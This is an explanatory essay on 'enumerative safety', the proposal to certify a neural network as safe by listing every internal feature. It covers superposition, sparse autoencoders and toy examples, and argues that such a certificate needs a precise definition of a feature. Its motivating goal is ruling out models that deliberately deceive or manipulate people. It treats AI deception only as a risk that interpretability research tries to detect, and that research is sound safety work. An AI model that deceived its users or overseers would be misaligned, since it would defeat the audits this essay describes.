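# Enumerative safety: certifying an AI model by listing all its features, and why that needs a definition of a feature

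## What is enumerative safety, and where did it come from?

Enumerative safety is a proposal for certifying that a neural network is safe. Researchers would list every feature in the network, meaning roughly the properties and variables that it represents and computes with. They would then check that no feature is dangerous or has a dangerous use. If the list is complete, the check also covers behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

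The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained network to work out what the network computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the reasoning behind the proposal in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, and they presented the proposal as a research ambition, with many reservations.

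### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. The next layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units that apply such a function are called neurons.

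Some neurons have a plain meaning. Researchers who studied the image classifier InceptionV1 in great detail found neurons that fire for curves at a particular angle. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic gives the example of a car detector, whose incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A weight on its own is just a number, but once somebody knows what the neurons at both ends represent, it can be read more like a line of a program. Features and the weights that connect them into one computation make up a circuit.

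Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons that fire for only one thing seem to be rare, so if someone listed what each neuron responds to, most entries would contain several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore look for directions instead. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one direction in the space represented gender. Elhage and colleagues generalise from cases like this, proposing that each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$ in the space of activations. When several features are active at once, with strengths $x_1, x_2$ and so on, the layer's activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A clean neuron is the special case in which a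 feature's direction runs along a single axis. They treat this as a hypothesis, and one argument for it is that the next layer can read off a feature stored this way with one weighted sum. They consider three working definitions of a feature but leave open which is right.

### More features than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. Because the directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

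Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a vector $x$ of $n$ made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the smaller space, $W^T$ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and $b$ holds one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

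$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a number that fixes how much an error on that feature costs.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always active, the network places the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

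The pentagon works because the network can remove the false readings that features cause in one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length one and a single feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each receive a false reading of about 0.31, and the other two features each receive one of about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can cancel the small positive ones. Without the ReLU, the network is linear and keeps only the $m$ most important features, however sparse the data.

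The experimenters could check all this because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their evidence that it does is circumstantial. The toy networks reproduce the mixture researchers find in practice, where some neurons respond to a single feature and others, called polysemantic, respond to several. Language models can also give facts about people so obscure that each must turn up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are presumably more such people than neurons.

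### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

If real networks do use superposition, it may be possible to recover the directions from recorded activations. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the assumption that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown stock. They ran text through a language model, saved the activations at one layer and trained an autoencoder to rebuild them:

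$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here $x$ has a new meaning, the vector of activations. The matrix $M$ is the dictionary, and its rows $f_i$ are the learned directions, or dictionary entries. The vector $c$ gives how strongly each entry is active on this input, $b$ is again a bias, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempted reconstruction of $x$. The experimenter sets the number of entries to a multiple $R$ of the number of activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the vectors that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied have 512 numbers, so $R = 2$ gives 1,024 entries.

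The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|c\|_1$$

The term $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, the squared length of the difference between the true activations and the rebuilt ones. The term $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $c$. It penalises every active entry, so training favours reconstructions that use few entries. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. Raising it leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every row of $M$ at one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the rows longer and the coefficients smaller.

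This loss doesn't measure meaning, or what the language model does with a direction. Researchers hope that the entries will match the model's own features, and then have to test whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the kind of text that activates an entry, and had a second model predict the entry's activity on other text from the description alone. By this measure the entries were on average easier to interpret than neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. One entry was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to an "s" coming next. The reconstructions were imperfect, so the dictionary didn't capture some of the information in the activations.

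### Why anyone would want a complete list

Elhage and colleagues explain their motive in a section headed "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". They would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but they saw no established way to show this. They suggest that a promising tool would be a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". In logic, a universal quantifier means "for every". Someone who can make a claim about every feature in a network is close to being able to say that it contains no circuits of a certain kind. They also hoped to catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought of in advance. A reader of the full list of features would come across these problems too, whereas a search for deception could find only deception. In a footnote they add that the claim would have to be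 about the circuits in which features take part, since any model that represents the world will also represent deception.

Ordinary testing cannot show that a model will never do something, such as lie. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the long-term goals of interpretability research, explains that this is because machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution. Engineers sample inputs of some kind and measure how well the model does on average. If a model gets through a million randomly drawn prompts without lying, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it lies on fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind, but not that it never lies. The test also doesn't show what happens on prompts of a different kind, which a model in use is bound to meet and which a hostile user can pick on purpose. Safety researchers worry about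 exactly these worst and unfamiliar cases.

No one can check a model on every possible input, because there are far too many. A model's features may number in the millions or billions, but they are finite, and the same features and weights produce its behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Olah therefore suggests that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over". Checking every feature instead of every input may be very hard but possible. An easier option would be to describe the model only on some narrow range of inputs, where fewer features are active and they interfere less. Elhage and colleagues reject this because, they argue, a useful statement about safety has to hold across the full range of inputs and beyond it.

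This approach depends heavily on the list being complete. In his talk, Olah worried about a feature that activates very rarely, a direction along which the model behaves totally differently. A list that missed only this feature could still fail to show that the model is safe.

### Listing features and undoing superposition

Elhage and colleagues treat listing features and undoing superposition as one task, because they argue that doing either would also achieve the other. In a network without superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so a list of the neurons is a list of the features.

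If someone already has the full list of feature directions for an ordinary network, which has superposition, they can use compressed sensing to work out which few features produced a given set of activations. Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that recovers long vectors from shorter ones when most of the longer vector's entries are zero. Here the recovered vector has one entry per feature, and it gives the activations of a larger, imaginary network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this unfolding the model, and they call any method that achieves it a "solution to superposition".

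The unfolding works "with high probability", and the pentagon shows why it isn't certain. A point halfway along the first direction may mean that the first feature is active at strength 0.5, or that its two neighbours are both active at about 0.81. We can choose the first reading only by assuming that few features are active at once. The equivalence therefore holds to the extent that features are directions and are sparse. The toy network has both properties because its designers chose them.

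They see three possible solutions. One is to train models that have no superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the activations is enough to do this, though it raises the loss. They expect removing superposition from a large language model to hurt its performance severely, since superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one. They think architectures that activate only some of their neurons for each input might reduce this effect.

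Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried this approach on small networks with 512 artificial features compressed into 64 input numbers. They found that networks with 1,024 neurons could reach the same loss with very different internal arrangements, depending on the learning rate. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron devoted to them alone, and five more had two. Starting the biases at negative values reliably steered training towards such arrangements. This is encouraging because the clean neurons did not reduce accuracy. However, the networks had twice as many neurons as features, and extra neurons require more computation. Even the cleanest networks also had about 64 neurons that responded to a large share of the features.

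Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and find its feature directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do. This doesn't hurt the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues foresaw other problems. In a network without superposition, the number of neurons determines how many features there are to list. Someone who searches for directions afterwards must decide how many to look for without such a count. Elhage and colleagues also found the scale daunting. They imagined a table of activations measuring millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it describes.

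The third option combines the other two by training a model to have less superposition, so that a later search for directions is easier. They thought all three looked feasible if a weak model is acceptable, but very difficult for a modern language model. They found one reason for hope in the toy networks, where superposition sets in abruptly as conditions change. Every model may therefore have a regime with no superposition.

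Most of the follow-up work described here searched for directions after training. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features and found that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. A later replication, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reported that the original method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. Cunningham and colleagues built directly on this work when they trained their dictionaries on Pythia models in 2023.

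### The name and the published definition

The strategic part of *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the idea without naming it. The name was in print two months later, on 16 November 2022, in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of conversations among researchers from several organisations. The interpretability team at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, wrote the post. It puts "enumerative safety" in quotation marks and describes it as something that researchers at Anthropic hoped to achieve. The post doesn't credit anyone with coining the phrase. The team thanks Olah and Tristan Hume, who both co-wrote the Anthropic paper, for their comments, so the phrase may well have started in informal conversation at Anthropic, though this is a guess.

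The post describes a fairly modest version, which involves checking random samples of features, or thoroughly studying the safety-critical parts of a model, to look for unexpected and worrying components. Conjecture's team also doubted that undoing superposition would be enough. A network might assign different features to vectors that differ only in length, and researchers who looked only at directions could then wrongly conclude that a capable model was safe. The network might also use kinds of representation that nobody can yet recognise, or it might have learned dense webs of correlation that do not break down into pieces a person can understand. The team reported that most researchers in the field expected large models to fall between this last possibility and a tidy collection of features.

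Olah was just as guarded. In February 2023 he called the aim "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy" and said that the field was nowhere near it. He saw two main obstacles, superposition and the size of modern models. He was more optimistic about size, because he thought that automation and larger patterns among the features might help. Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, he described the aim as "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. He also found it very unclear how anyone would express "deliberate" in a formal claim, which would be needed to rule out deliberate lies and manipulation.

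Cunningham and colleagues defined enumerative safety in September 2023, at the end of a paper that called it an "ambitious dream" of the field. They define it as explaining a model's computations in terms that humans understand, using a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people. They cite Elhage and colleagues for the idea and hope that their own technique is a step towards it. Their stated goal of a guarantee is stronger than what Elhage and colleagues had hoped for a year earlier, which was a significant step towards showing that certain circuits do not exist.

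The definition uses the word "feature" without explaining it. When an audience member pressed him on this in February 2023, Olah answered, "I don't have a super compelling definition of what a feature is." He believed a feature is something like a fundamental unit of a network's computation, but said he did not know how to define that properly. The best he could offer was the toy model, where the experimenters choose the features before training.

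## Why does a complete list need a definition of a feature?

Olah had no definition of a feature in 2023, and researchers kept finding features without one. Whether the lack of a definition matters depends on how the features are used. It matters a great deal for a safety certificate, and the reason is easiest to see if we write the certificate out as an argument.

### The certificate as an argument

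1. The model has a definite set of features.
2. The list contains every feature in that set.
3. Every label on the list is correct.
4. No feature on the list is dangerous, and the model puts none of them to a dangerous use.
5. Everything the model does comes from its features and the way its weights combine them.

Therefore, the model is safe.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Elhage and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues describe the aim in a few sentences and leave several of these premises unstated. The second half of premise 4 is needed because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone, so a reviewer has to know both what is on the list and where in the network each item goes. Premise 5 is needed because even a perfect list of features would prove nothing about behaviour that came from something other than features.

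The first two premises are neither true nor false until somebody defines "feature", because until then we don't know which things they are about. If a feature is a neuron, a list of all the neurons is complete. If a feature is any function of the input, which is one of the meanings Elhage and colleagues consider, no finite list can be complete, because there are infinitely many such functions. Similarly, nobody can say whether a list of Scotland's mountains is complete before deciding how high a mountain must be and when two summits belong to one mountain.

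Agreement on the clear cases, such as the neurons that detect curves, doesn't help much, because disputes about whether a list is complete are about the items that are not on it, and many of those will be unclear cases.

### What the definition has to do

A definition that could support the certificate has to meet four demands.

To list all of a model's features, we need to define what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. But the mixture also has a direction in activation space, so without a rule that excludes such mixtures, the list would never end.

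The definition also has to say when two entries are the same feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall a dictionary entry that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three entries in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. The smaller dictionary may have merged three features, or the larger one may have split one feature into three. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and also found different entries with nearly identical directions, especially among the entries that contribute most to the reconstruction.

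The third demand is that the answer not depend on the analyst's settings. Premise 1 is about the model's features. If a researcher can change the set of features by choosing a bigger dictionary, without changing the model, the set is a property of the researcher's method, not of the model. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advised researchers to pick whichever size suits the task.

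Lastly, the features have to cover everything that drives the model's behaviour, or premise 5 fails. This makes it harder to keep the list readable. If only properties that people can name count as features, the list is easy to check but omits anything else the model uses.

Leask and colleagues use a similar standard, calling a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Uniqueness is close to the requirement that settings make no difference, and completeness is close to coverage. A certificate doesn't seem to need atomicity. A list of compound units would be enough, as long as the definition specifies which compounds belong on it and a reader can judge whether each one is dangerous.

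Zhang and Wang instead call a dictionary complete if it covers every concept that a researcher wants to explain, at a stated level of detail. They reasonably complain that the field adopted one measure of dictionary quality after another without first saying what the measures were for. Their definition suits someone who wants to explain a model's answers in familiar terms, but it can't support a certificate. A danger that nobody has thought of is not among the researcher's chosen concepts, so the dictionary would count as complete without it. One of the main reasons for wanting a full list was the hope of catching such dangers.

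### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that they credit to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. A model represents the colour and the shape of an object. There are three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), so there are nine possible objects. To put numbers on the example, suppose that the model stores the colours and shapes as six directions of length one, all at right angles. For a red triangle, the activations are then

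$$x = w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{triangle}}$$

One dictionary has six entries, which are these six directions. It rebuilds the red triangle with two active entries, each at strength 1. Another dictionary has nine entries, one for each coloured shape. Its entry for red triangles points halfway between "red" and "triangle":

$$f_{\text{red triangle}} = \frac{w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{triangle}}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x = \sqrt{2}\, f_{\text{red triangle}}$$

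Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the entry's length at one. This dictionary needs only one active entry, at a strength of about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild all nine objects exactly.

The loss that Cunningham and colleagues used adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the strengths, but no penalty for the number of entries in the list. For each object the penalty is $2\alpha$ with the list of six and about $1.41\alpha$ with the list of nine. Training therefore favours the list of nine, even though we built the model out of six directions.

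Other ways of scoring a dictionary do penalize extra entries. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) puts one penalty on the entries active for each input and another on every entry in the dictionary. In a simplified version, each active entry adds $a$ to the total penalty and each dictionary entry adds $b$. Over $N$ pictures, the list of six has a total penalty of $2aN + 6b$ and the list of nine has $aN + 9b$. The list of nine has the lower penalty when $aN$ is greater than $3b$. Which list scores better therefore depends on the two penalties the analyst chooses and on how many pictures the analyst happens to collect.

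Something like this seems to happen in language models. Leask and colleagues took a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries and trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries themselves, to see whether they would break down into simpler parts. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of an entry's parts, it picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the entries' directions, and the experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-2 also uses "Einstein" as a single unit.

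Smith's example is about how to describe a model, but we can extend it to safety. Suppose that only red triangles are dangerous, much as bleach and ammonia are ordinary products that give off toxic gas when mixed. A reviewer who reads the list of nine features finds an entry for "red triangle" and refuses the certificate, while a reviewer who reads the list of six finds separate entries for "red" and "triangle" and sees nothing alarming. Both lists describe the same model with correct labels, and each is complete by its own definition of a feature.

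The second reviewer still has to check how the model uses its features, and this might reveal the danger. For instance, a neuron in the next layer might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{red}} + x_{\text{triangle}} - 1)$, where $x_{\text{red}}$ and $x_{\text{triangle}}$ are the strengths of the two features. Its output is positive only when both are active. But this requires the reviewer to check combinations of features. Six features make 15 pairs and a million make about 500 billion, not counting groups of three or more.

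Listing features is supposed to make reviewing a network manageable by letting people check one item at a time. This works only if dangers appear as single features or in a small number of combinations, which depends on how features are defined. Lists based on different definitions can describe the same network, much as two coordinate systems describe the same space, and I think a reviewer who followed every computation to the end would reach the same verdict with either list. But a reviewer who could do that would already understand the whole network.

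Pictures with two objects are harder still because of what neuroscientists call the binding problem, which Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote. A red triangle next to a blue square activates "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square", and so does a blue triangle next to a red square. If the layer's activations are just the sum of the four features' directions, they are identical for both pictures, and no dictionary for that layer can show whether the triangle is red. A model that responds differently to the two pictures must store which color goes with which shape in some other form, and the definition of a feature would have to cover that form too.

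### When the inputs settle the question

The choice between lists may be less arbitrary than the example suggests. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ feature directions out of a stock of $M$, and that the directions differ enough that the sum reveals which features are active. They prove that, if the inputs are rich enough, any other dictionary of this kind that rebuilds every activation vector needs at least $K$ active entries on some input. If it has fewer than $M$ entries, it needs at least $2K$ active entries on some input.

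"Rich" means that every group of $K$ features occurs together somewhere in the inputs, in many different proportions. The coloured shapes fail both parts of this condition, because no object is both red and blue, and colour and shape always have equal strength. This is why the list of nine needs only one active entry to describe each object, while the list of six needs two.

A single new kind of input, such as a patch of red with no shape, would rule out the list of nine. Every entry in that list contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so no combination of entries adds up to red alone. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. The person could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree standing by itself.

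The theorem is the best reason I know to think that a model might have one correct list, but we still need a definition of a feature because the theorem starts from one. Peng and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and they say the theorem does not prove that such features exist. Real inputs also don't meet the theorem's richness condition. For example, every poodle is a dog, so "poodle" never occurs without "dog". Peng and colleagues find that the directions are no longer strictly unique in such cases, although each feature is active on the same inputs in all the alternatives they consider.

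They also tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This supports the theory, because many researchers had expected features to keep splitting as dictionaries grew. But a certificate has to cover every feature, and the other 30% of directions lacked a close match in at least one larger dictionary.

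### Complete lists that explain nothing

It is easy to make a list that leaves nothing out. A list of a layer's neurons rebuilds the layer's activations perfectly, because the neurons' outputs are the activations. It also meets the four demands, since anyone can tell what counts as a neuron and when two neurons are the same one, the analyst has no settings to choose, and everything the layer computes passes through its neurons. But premise 3 fails for this list, because a neuron that fires for several unrelated things has no short label that is true. The definition of a feature must therefore meet the four demands and also pick out units that a person can label and judge.

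Wrong labels can be hard to notice. Zhang and Wang imagine an entry that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. If a researcher checks the label on 1,000 random tokens, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In that case, the check would not reveal that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation vector the model ever produces. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares such options for GPT-2 by counting the bits needed to write down the activations for one token. The raw activations take 5,376 bits, or 7 bits for each of 768 numbers. A sparse dictionary takes 1,405 bits but reconstructs them only approximately. In the paper's extreme case, the dictionary covers every possible text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary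 of 50,257, so it has $50{,}257^{128}$ entries, a number with 602 digits.

In that dictionary, exactly one entry is active at a time and nothing is missing. However, the only possible label for an entry is the text that activates it, so a reviewer checking the list for danger would have to check every possible input. Olah had suggested listing features because nobody can do that. A dictionary with one entry for each text in some collection would be shorter but would cover only that collection.

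So a certificate needs a list of all the model's features, under a definition that meets the four demands. Each feature's label also has to be true.

### Finding one and ruling out all

People who only want to find things inside a model don't need most of this. To show that a small language model had something that responded to apostrophes, Cunningham and colleagues needed one dictionary entry and a test of what happened when they removed it. It didn't matter whether the entry was one feature or two, or how many other features they had missed.

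Let $D(f)$ mean "feature $f$ serves to deceive people". An existence claim and an absence claim then look like this:

$$\exists f\, D(f) \qquad\qquad \forall f\, \neg D(f)$$

The formula on the left means that at least one such feature exists, and a single clear example proves it. The formula on the right means that no such feature exists. Proving that requires checking everything $f$ could stand for, and therefore knowing what counts as a feature. If the definition is vague, a clear example can still prove the first formula, but the second remains unsettled.

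Smith also distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Smith thinks looking for features may be a good way to find worrying behaviour. But enumerative safety needs the much stronger assumption that the model represents everything explicitly and in terms people can understand, which Smith doubts.

Some claims that a feature is absent can be true even when the definition of a feature is vague. Neither list of coloured shapes has an entry for yellow, so "there is no yellow feature" is true on both. A cautious reviewer could sensibly certify only what holds under every reasonable definition of a feature, but would need to know which definitions are reasonable and check each one. This approach also gives no answer about red triangles, the only dangerous thing in the example.

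### Could perfect reconstruction replace a definition?

Measuring how well a dictionary rebuilds a model's activations may partly test whether it is complete, without a definition of "feature". Zhang and Wang use the quality of the reconstruction as a stand-in for completeness. If a dictionary rebuilt a layer's activations with zero error on every possible input, it would cover everything in those activations, and coverage is one of the four demands. Zero error on only a sample of inputs would show much less, since a sample can easily miss a rare feature.

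But we can't use reconstruction error to identify which entries are features, because the list of six colours and shapes, the list of nine, the list of neurons and the dictionary with one entry per text all have zero error.

Researchers meet this limit when they compare different kinds of dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares single directions with blocks of several dimensions as units for describing the activations of DINOv3, a vision model. To compare them on equal terms, the paper has to bring in an outside criterion, minimum description length, which favours whichever dictionary lets someone transmit the activations in the fewest bits at a chosen accuracy. At the accuracy tested, the blocks beat single directions. The best blocks had between two and four dimensions, with fewer dimensions working better as the dictionary grew. So even with this criterion, the preferred unit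 depended on the size of the dictionary, which the analyst chooses.

For the coloured shapes, minimum description length can produce a tie between the list of nine and the list of six. If all nine objects are equally common, identifying the active entry in the list of nine takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. With the list of six, naming the colour and the shape takes $\log_2 3$ bits each, which gives the same total. Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary would favour the list of six, but somebody has to decide whether to count them and how much data to spread them over.

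### Definitions that arrive late

Elhage and colleagues might answer that it is too early to ask for a definition, since they think it is probably important not to settle on one prematurely. They cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians revise their definitions as they work. Its main example is the formula that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. For a cube this gives $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. Mathematicians could either give up the formula or decide that a hollow cube was not the kind of solid they had meant.

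This is good advice for research. Researchers can collect examples and test guesses without a fixed definition of "feature", just as geneticists studied genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. A definition fixed in 2022 might well have excluded the right answer.

A certificate makes a claim about every feature, and people will rely on that claim when they decide whether to use the model. Mathematicians could not settle whether every solid obeys Euler's formula while they disagreed about whether a hollow cube counts as a solid. If researchers certify a model before they define "feature", the definition may include things that nobody checked.

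## Does any existing definition of a feature meet the need?

Researchers have proposed many definitions of a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things papers call features, and attributes the variety to genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. Most of these definitions were meant as research tools. A certificate needs a definition that settles what counts as a feature and when two entries are the same feature, doesn't depend on the analyst's settings, and covers everything that drives the model's behaviour.

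### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Under the broadest, a feature is any function of the input. Whatever a layer computes is a function of the input, so the definition leaves nothing out. Two features are the same if they take the same value on every input, regardless of any settings the analyst chooses. But the resulting list is endless and full of functions the model may never compute, such as the number of times the letter "e" occurs in a prompt. Elhage and colleagues also objected that the features researchers had observed seemed special, like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and that the same ones formed reliably in one model after another.

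Their second definition limits features to properties that people can understand. Every item on the list would then have a label that a reviewer could judge. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, may well use some chemical structure that no chemist understands yet, and that this should still count as a feature. This objection rules the definition out for a certificate, because the list would exclude any danger that nobody understands. Whether a property is understandable also depends on the reader.

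Some definitions published in 2026 still refer to a human reader. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) defines a feature as any component that meaningfully represents a model's internals in a way a human can understand. It also defines an "effective feature" as a coarse, possibly composite feature that accounts for most of some measured quantity at a given scale, so the list of effective features may change with the scale.

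The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature, relative to a concept $c$, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence or expression of $c$ and is causally relevant to it. The causal requirement is an improvement because researchers have to intervene on the structure, which rules out structures that merely correlate with the concept. But like Zhang and Wang's notion of completeness, the definition starts from a concept someone has already chosen. The review also warns that the structure a researcher finds may be only one of many that represent the same concept. If two researchers find different structures for "deception", the definition doesn't settle whether the model has one deception feature or two.

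Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Written out, a property $P$ is a feature if

$$\exists N\ \ \forall n \ge N:\ \text{a network with } n \text{ neurons dedicates one of them to } P$$

They compare this to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus, which also require something to hold from some point onwards. The definition works well for curve detectors, which appear in vision models of many sizes above a certain minimum. It also seems to exclude "cat plus car", since no network would benefit much from dedicating a neuron to that.

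They admit that the definition is slightly circular, presumably because researchers can only tell whether a network is large enough for a property by checking whether the property has a neuron. They also expect that even arbitrarily large networks will keep many of their features in superposition. As networks grow, any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron, provided that features differ in importance, but there may be no size at which a researcher could list every feature from the neurons. By their own account, the definition is little help with features that researchers only suspect or see in superposition, and most features fall into those two groups.

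The definition is also hard to use for a certificate because it depends on other networks. Suppose a small model relies on a crude rule of thumb that larger models replace with something better. No large network has a neuron for the crude rule, so the rule isn't a feature under this definition, even though it drives the small model's behaviour. No experiment could prove that a property isn't a feature, either, because a still larger network might give it a neuron.

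### The entries of a dictionary

Many researchers use the word "feature" for whatever a sparse autoencoder has learned. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) and *Interpretability as Compression* both explicitly use it this way, though the latter says in a footnote that it doesn't guarantee these features are the "true" factors behind the data. A stricter notion, the "atom", comes from discussion of Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. An atom is a direction with a specific function in the model, and training a sparse autoencoder doesn't ensure that the directions it learns have such functions.

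The definition is at least definite enough that anyone can count and number the entries. If a feature is a dictionary entry, the list of features is complete by definition as soon as training ends. But the safety argument also needs the premise that everything the model does comes from its features, and that premise is now in doubt. The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct isn't an entry, and it can also affect the output.

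The definition also offers no way to match the entries of two dictionaries, so a researcher has to decide how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites Leask and colleagues' results and concludes that the entries are underdetermined as mechanisms.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A dictionary entry is a single direction, but some of what a model represents may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle in calendar order, and the months as another circle.

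They define a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that turns some of the possible inputs into vectors of $d_f$ numbers. This alone would let anyone glue two unrelated features together and call the result one feature, so they add a test for whether a feature can be split. Rotate and shift the feature's space, then cut the coordinates into two groups:

$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{a} \\ \mathbf{b} \end{pmatrix}$$

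Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the rotation and $\mathbf{c}$ the shift. The feature is reducible if, for some choice of these, the distribution of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over the inputs that activate it has one of two forms:

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

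In the first form, which they call separable, the two parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. In the second, a mixture, $\mathbf{b}$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs and nonzero on the rest. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed. A continuous circle has neither form. It is not separable because, however you turn it, a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two are not independent. It is not a mixture because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

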